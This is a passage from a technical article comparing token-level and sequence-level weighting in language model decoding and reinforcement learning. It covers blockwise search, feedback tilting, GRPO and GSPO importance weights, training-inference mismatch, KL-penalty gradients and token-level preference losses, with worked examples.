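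These replacements made up about 4% of the text, and the base model wrote the rest. The replacements raised the share of correct answers on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The average response also grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens.

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised the score to 13.2%. Using the base model's most probable token at the later points of disagreement raised it only to 14.7%. So most of the remaining gain came from the trained model's choice of tokens rather than less random sampling. The experiment didn't save compute, since both models had to run at every step.

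### Selecting blocks of tokens

Decoding block by block is a compromise between decoding token by token and response by response. The method draws several candidates for the next block, keeps the best one and continues from there. In the coin example, suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the method draws 30 candidates for each block. It generates 30,000 tokens whatever the block length, but the results depend heavily on that length.

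| Block length | Average share of heads | Least total divergence for that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53% | 2 nats |
| 100 | 60% | 21 nats |
| 10 | 81% | 209 nats |
| 1 | almost 100% | 693 nats |

Shorter blocks require fewer samples but do not reduce divergence. Their advantage over whole-response selection at equal compute grows with response length, because the number of samples needed depends on the length of a block rather than the whole response. Dependence between tokens favors longer blocks, since a short block can have a high reward and still lead to a poor continuation, just as a one-token block would usually begin with A in the earlier example. If a token's influence fades over a known distance, blocks several times longer than that distance lose little. With long-range dependence there may be no such distance, so the score for a block must also predict later reward.

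Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, compared block selection with best-of-30 on eight language models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method scores partial responses with a reward model and draws more candidates for early blocks than for late ones. The tasks were avoiding harmful answers on two datasets, writing positive film reviews and solving grade-school math problems. They measured how often GPT-4.1 judged each method's response better than one from the original model.

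Block selection had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on mathematics, with 77.2% against 53.7%. The exception was Pythia-6.9B on the same task, with 19.1% against 21.7%.

The two methods had the same budget for generated tokens, but block selection ran the reward model after every block instead of once per response. For the mathematics problems, the reward model had 7 billion parameters, about as many as the language models, so the total compute was not equal.

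Comparing ways to divide the budget gives some evidence of dependence. With four blocks and 12 candidates, for example, one can draw 3 per block or 6, 3, 2 and 1. If blocks were independent and had equally variable rewards, equal numbers would be best, because each additional candidate adds less than the one before. Quamar and colleagues found that concentrating candidates on early blocks worked better than equal numbers on all four datasets, and concentrating them on late blocks worked worse. Early blocks may therefore influence the rest of the response, though the result could also arise if many responses ended before the last blocks. The main comparison didn't vary response length, so it can't show whether the advantage grows with length.

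### Tilting tokens with feedback

Bregman tilting, a recent token-level method from Block and colleagues, is designed for problems that a model attempts several times. After each attempt, the model receives written feedback, such as the result of a failed test. The usual approach adds this feedback to the prompt. Bregman tilting also scores each candidate token by its log-probability with the feedback in the prompt minus its log-probability without it, then shifts the model's next-token probabilities towards tokens with high scores.

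One version is the ordinary exponential tilt. Another damps the change for unlikely tokens, where a large score may be an error. To leading order, it multiplies the change in a rare token's log-probability by the token's probability. The damped version used a step size of 48 instead of 1, so the log-probability of a token with probability 0.001 changed about a twentieth as much as under the exponential tilt.

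Neither version includes the sequence-level correction. The token scores in a response add up to the log-ratio of the response's probabilities with and without feedback, which we can treat as a reward for the whole response. With a step size of 1, the exact exponential tilt would multiply each token's weight by the average of this probability ratio over the token's continuations, drawn with feedback in the prompt. This factor is larger for tokens after which the feedback changes later predictions more. Block and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a small step improves the chance that a token leads to a correct answer if the scores are positively correlated with that chance. For the damped version, this correlation gives extra weight to likely tokens.

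The tests used Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two programming and two mathematics benchmarks, with prompts that either combined several earlier attempts or showed only the latest one. Each run had five rounds and 16 parallel attempts per problem. The exponential tilt and the damped version both beat prompting alone in all eight settings. On AIME 2025, with combined attempts, prompting alone scored 80.7%, the exponential tilt 84.5% and the damped version 85.9%. The gains were smallest on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with only the latest attempt shown, where the scores were 38.6%, 39.9% and 41.0%, respectively.

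These tests did not match compute between tilting and prompting. Tilting took only 1.09 to 1.34 times as long per token, but it runs the model on a second prompt at every step, which doubles the number of sequences to process. Block and colleagues didn't compare their method with a sequence-level tilt or report results by response length. Token-level tilting can clearly help with little extra waiting time, but the further gain from adding a correction for later tokens to the same scores has not been measured.

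## Token-level and sequence-level weights in training

Tilting each token at decoding time can fail because it uses only the immediate reward. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the model one token at a time, but it usually multiplies every token's update by the reward of the whole response, so an early token gets credit for what follows it. The choice between token-level and sequence-level weights concerns importance weights, which correct for training on responses that a slightly older version of the model wrote.

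### Why training needs importance weights

Let q be the model in training. The gradient of its expected reward is

∇E_q[r(Y)] = E_q[ r(Y) Σ_t ∇log q(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ].

To estimate this, developers sample responses and make the tokens of high-reward responses more likely. Sampling is slow, so they usually draw a large batch from the current model, q_old, split it into smaller batches and update the model after each one. From the second update onwards, q is no longer the model that wrote the responses. An importance weight W corrects for this:

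E_q[r(Y)] = E_{q_old}[W r(Y)], with W = q(Y)/q_old(Y) = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_m,

where w_t is the ratio of the new to the old probability of token t, given the tokens before it.

This identity holds no matter how the tokens depend on each other, but W is very noisy. If each w_t has variance v given the earlier tokens, W has variance (1+v)^m − 1. With v = 0.01, a typical token ratio is within about 10% of 1, yet the variance of W is 1.7 at 100 tokens and about 21,000 at 1,000. Practical algorithms therefore replace W with something less noisy.

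### GRPO and GSPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, gives each token its own weight. It draws G responses to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each, A_i, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then maximises

(1/G) Σ_i (1/m_i) Σ_t min( w_{i,t} A_i, clip(w_{i,t}, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i ).

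The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range [1−ε, 1+ε] with the nearest endpoint. If a response has a positive advantage and a token's ratio exceeds 1+ε, that token stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1−ε.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response:

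w̄_i = (w_{i,1} × … × w_{i,m_i})^(1/m_i),

and maximises

(1/G) Σ_i min( w̄_i A_i, clip(w̄_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i ).

Suppose a response has four tokens with ratios 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.75. Their product is W = 1.0125, and its fourth root is w̄ = 1.003. The table gives the weight on each token's gradient, using the clipping ranges from the paper's experiments, which are 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO and 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO. Both methods also divide these weights by four, the length of the response.

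| Token ratio | GRPO, positive advantage | GRPO, negative advantage | GSPO, positive advantage | GSPO, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.003 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.003 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.003 |

The exact correction would give every token a weight of 1.0125. GRPO weights tokens unequally and drops individual tokens, while GSPO weights them equally and keeps or drops the whole response.

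The length-normalised ratio removes almost all of the correction in a long response, so it is not an importance weight. If W is 22,000 for a 1,000-token response, w̄ is only 1.01. GSPO's clipping range works more like a limit on the average log-ratio per token. It allows W between 0.74 and 1.49 for 1,000 tokens, and between about 0.05 and 55 for 10,000 tokens.

### The GSPO experiments

Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and split each batch into four. With the same compute, GSPO reached a higher training reward than GRPO and did better on mathematics and programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

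The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through a small part of the network. After a single update, about 10% of the experts the router chose for the same response had changed, which made token ratios fluctuate widely. Unlike GSPO, GRPO converged normally only with Routing Replay, which stores the old model's choice of experts and reuses it when computing the new probabilities.

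GRPO's weight for a token leaves out the ratios of all the other tokens. This flaw is more basic than the one to which Zheng, Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's instability, which is that each weight uses a single sample from a next-token distribution. Their explanation is incomplete because GSPO also has only one sample of each response, and an importance weight needs to be right only on average over a batch.

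GSPO's weights may not matter much either. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that kept the clipping but removed the weights, again on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The training curves mostly overlapped. This is plausible because w̄ is so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes little. The benefit of GSPO may therefore come from deciding whether to clip each response, rather than each token.

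These results are weak evidence about dependence between tokens. When an update is small, the log-ratios of different tokens, like the per-token gradients discussed earlier, are nearly uncorrelated even in strongly dependent text, so the noise in log w̄ shrinks like 1/√m with or without long memory. This averaging of noise best explains GSPO's advantage on mixture-of-experts models.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO's single ratio per response obscures which tokens deserve credit, and that GSPO often needs narrow clipping ranges, which can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) proposes ratios for segments of a response as a compromise. However, GRPO's token weights don't assign credit for reward either, because all tokens in a response share one advantage and a token's ratio measures only how far its probability has moved. Assigning credit to individual tokens requires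 a separate advantage for each token, which a variant of GSPO also allows.

### The token-level loss as an approximation

A later paper from the Qwen team gives a better justification for token-level weights. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each ratio as w_t = 1 + x_t and multiply out:

W = 1 + Σ_t x_t + Σ_{s<t} x_s x_t + …

If every x_t is small, we can drop the products. The remaining terms give the token-level objective E_{q_old}[r(Y) Σ_t w_t], without GRPO's division by length. In the four-token example, the approximation to W is 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 + 0 − 0.25 = 1.15, compared with an exact value of 1.0125.

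At q = q_old, this objective has the same gradient as the expected reward, regardless of how tokens depend on each other. Token-level training therefore follows the sequence-level gradient on average when every update uses a fresh batch. The two gradients differ only when the model has moved away from the one that generated the responses.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the error exactly. Since W − 1 is the sum of x_t × w_{t+1} × … × w_m over all t, the change in expected reward equals

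E_{q_old}[ r(Y) Σ_t x_t ] − E_{q_old}[ r(Y) Σ_t x_t (1 − w_{t+1} × … × w_m) ].

The first term is the token-level estimate, and the second is its error. The estimate is what we would get if the old model finished the response after each changed token, but the new model finishes it.

If tokens are independent under both models and the reward is additive, a short calculation shows that the error is zero, because changing the probability of one token doesn't affect the expected reward from any other token. So the token-level loss is exact in the setting of the 2024 theorem, and any error comes from dependence between tokens or from a reward that isn't additive.

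The two-state Markov chain from earlier, which stays in its current state with probability 0.9, shows the effect of dependence. If an update raises the probability of leaving the unrewarded state from 0.1 to 0.15 and changes nothing else, the average reward in any long response rises from 0.5 to about 0.6. The token-level loss predicts 0.625, which overstates the gain by about 25%, because the updated model spends less time in the unrewarded state and so has fewer chances to leave it.

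A whole-response reward can cause a much larger error even when tokens are independent. Suppose an update raises the accuracy of each step from 98% to 98.5% in the earlier example, where all 100 steps of a solution must be correct. The pass rate rises by 8.8 percentage points, while the token-level loss predicts a rise of 6.8 points. With 400 steps, the predicted gain is 31% of the true gain, and with 1,000 steps it is 3%.

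### How the error grows with length

Qi and colleagues prove that the error is at most

2ξ m(m−1) D²,

where ξ is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions. The factor m(m−1) counts pairs of tokens, because a change at one token can affect the consequences of a change at any later one. The bound allows for the worst possible dependence. If the text and the update both depend only on the last few tokens and the reward is additive, only nearby pairs can interact, and their number grows in proportion to m.

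Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how weak such bounds are for long responses. For m = 4,096 tokens, a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token and a reward between 0 and 1, the standard bound on the error is 1,677. Their tighter bounds grow as m^1.5 or m, and the best gives 4.1 if the two models' distributions over whole responses are also known to be close. They call the 4.1 bound non-vacuous, but expected reward cannot change by more than 1. In their example, the total variation distance between the response distributions is 0.05, which already limits the change to 0.05.

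Position matters in the bound because a change at token t can affect the m − t tokens after it. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CPPO, sets stricter limits on early tokens and also limits the average divergence of the text generated so far. It had the best average scores on three years of AIME problems at every model size tested. CPPO relies directly on dependence between tokens, but we can't tell from the scores how long a token's influence lasts, since stricter limits could also help by reducing noise.

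Clipping can also be improved in ways unrelated to memory. Qi and colleagues point out that raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which GRPO clips, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% but gives a ratio of 0.81, which GRPO may leave unclipped. They therefore limit the distance between next-token distributions instead of the ratio.

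### Differences between sampling and training software

The two sets of probabilities can differ even without any update. Developers usually sample responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding differences between the programs change the token probabilities. Zheng, Lin and colleagues split each token ratio into two factors, one for this numerical mismatch and one for updates made to the model since it generated the response.

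They tested the split on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using 4,096 mathematics problems and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. To make the mismatch severe, they sampled at lower numerical precision than they used for training. With a fresh batch for every update, token-level weights gave the best and most stable results. Training without the weights soon collapsed. Since the model had not changed between sampling and training, the collapse came from the software, not from outdated responses.

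Dividing each response's loss by its length, as GRPO and GSPO both do, kept training stable but lowered the scores. This gives each token of a 1,000-token response a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response, so the result is no longer the gradient of expected reward. When the team reused each batch for several updates, training stayed stable only with both clipping and Routing Replay. They didn't compare their method with GSPO, but the results show that token-level weights can work on mixture-of-experts models.

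Averaging over a response can also hide a serious mismatch. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces training collapses to a few tokens, or even one, whose probability was above 0.4 in the sampling software but as low as 0.01 in the training software. In a 1,000-token response, one such token lowers w̄ by only 0.4%, and if the advantage is positive, GSPO's clipping doesn't remove the response. Some sequence-level corrections failed in these cases. This contradicts the GSPO paper's suggestion that whole-response probabilities tolerate mismatch well enough to use the sampling software's probabilities directly.

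Li, Liu and colleagues found the opposite problem with token-level clipping. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, it made the mismatch worse, while discarding every response that contained a token with a divergence above 0.05 nats kept training stable. This rule discards long responses more often. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, the rule discards 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones. Dependence between tokens does matter here, because the rule discards fewer responses if violations cluster in the same ones.

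*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) combines the two approaches by limiting extreme token weights and then rejecting responses with a large accumulated mismatch. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, finds that the mismatch behaves like a random shift in a token's log-odds, with about the same spread for likely and unlikely tokens. A shift of 1 multiplies a probability of 0.01 by 2.7 but one of 0.99 by only 1.006, so Killian's method caps the weights of likely tokens more tightly.

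The right correction also depends on what causes the difference. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) report in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a correction that stabilises training under numerical mismatch can fail when the responses come from an outdated model, and vice versa. A comparison of token-level and sequence-level weights that mixes both causes therefore can't isolate the effect of dependence between tokens.

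### The KL penalty and its gradient

Dependence has a clearer effect on the penalty for moving away from the reference model Q. Let

ℓ_t = log( q(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) / Q(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ).

By the chain rule, the expected sum of these terms over responses from q is exactly KL(q ‖ Q). But the gradient of the divergence is

E_q[ Σ_t ∇log q(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) × (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_m) ].

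Each token's gradient includes all later terms, because the token affects which contexts the model reaches. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, note that many implementations differentiate a separate loss for each token. Even if each loss is correct by itself, differentiating them separately keeps only ℓ_t and drops the later terms.

Suppose the reference model starts a response with A or B with equal probability. After A, the trained model continues exactly as the reference model would, while after B its continuation has a fixed divergence of 2 nats. The gradient of a separate penalty on each token leaves A and B at 50% each, so the expected total divergence is 1 nat. The full gradient lowers the probability of B to 12%, which reduces the total to 0.57 nats. The two gradients differ only because the later divergence depends on the first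 token.

Tang and Munos tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. Gradients that included the later terms reduced the sequence divergence faster than the best token-level version, and making these gradients less noisy helped further. One way to do that is to leave out the terms before token t, which average to zero. Amini and colleagues also reduce noise by extending their more precise divergence estimate to gradients. But computing each next-token term exactly doesn't restore the effect on later terms.

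The other common error concerns the divergence estimator. The simplest estimator, K1, is ℓ_t. Another, K3, is exp(−ℓ_t) − 1 + ℓ_t, which has the same average and usually less noise. Developers either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations of estimator and method in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

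| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient, training collapsed | Gradient of the reversed divergence at each token, stable training |

GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a weak penalty, using K1 in the reward instead raised scores on average by 6% (in relative terms) on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. When the responses came from much older versions of the model, both stable combinations prevented the instability that occurred without a penalty.

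These gains can't be attributed to dependence alone, because K3 in the loss leaves out the later terms and also penalises KL(Q ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ Q). The imitation experiment is better evidence, because it also compares token-level and sequence-level gradients for the same divergence. The choice may matter less when the model stays close to the reference, where Tang and Munos found nearly the same trade-off between reward and divergence with K3 in the loss as with the correct estimator.

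### Token-level preference losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution gives the reward as

r(y) = (1/β) [ log(q(y)/Q(y)) + log Z(β) ].

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses have the same prompt, so log Z(β) cancels. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, DPO minimises

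−log σ( (1/β) [ log(q(y⁺)/Q(y⁺)) − log(q(y⁻)/Q(y⁻)) ] ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, but the loss is still sequence-level because only the two totals matter.

A token-level reward needs a normalising sum for each prefix. *CHiP* (2025) notes that these sums don't cancel, because the preferred and rejected responses have different prefixes. Dependence between tokens causes this problem. If tokens are independent and each symbol has a fixed score, the normalising sum is the same at every position, so it cancels between responses of equal length.

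Token-level methods therefore need an extra term or a different model of preferences. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), TDPO converts preferences between responses into token-level rewards and constrains divergence at each token. The survey reports that token-level losses give finer control but take longer to train, and that an error at one token can affect the whole response. *TGDPO* (2025) instead uses a learned reward for each token to guide DPO.

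*TokenRatio* (2026) argues that TDPO and similar methods still fit a sequence-level model of preferences and only distribute its signal differently over tokens. It proposes a model of preferences between tokens, trained on the same comparisons of whole responses. But these comparisons contain limited information about single tokens. If the preferred response differs from the other in 200 places, the label doesn't show which differences mattered.

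Comparing single steps avoids part of this difficulty. The survey describes methods that train on pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps. If both steps continue the same text, they share a normalising sum, which cancels as in DPO. The label must then reflect how each step affects the rest of the solution, since a step can look correct and still lead to a dead end.
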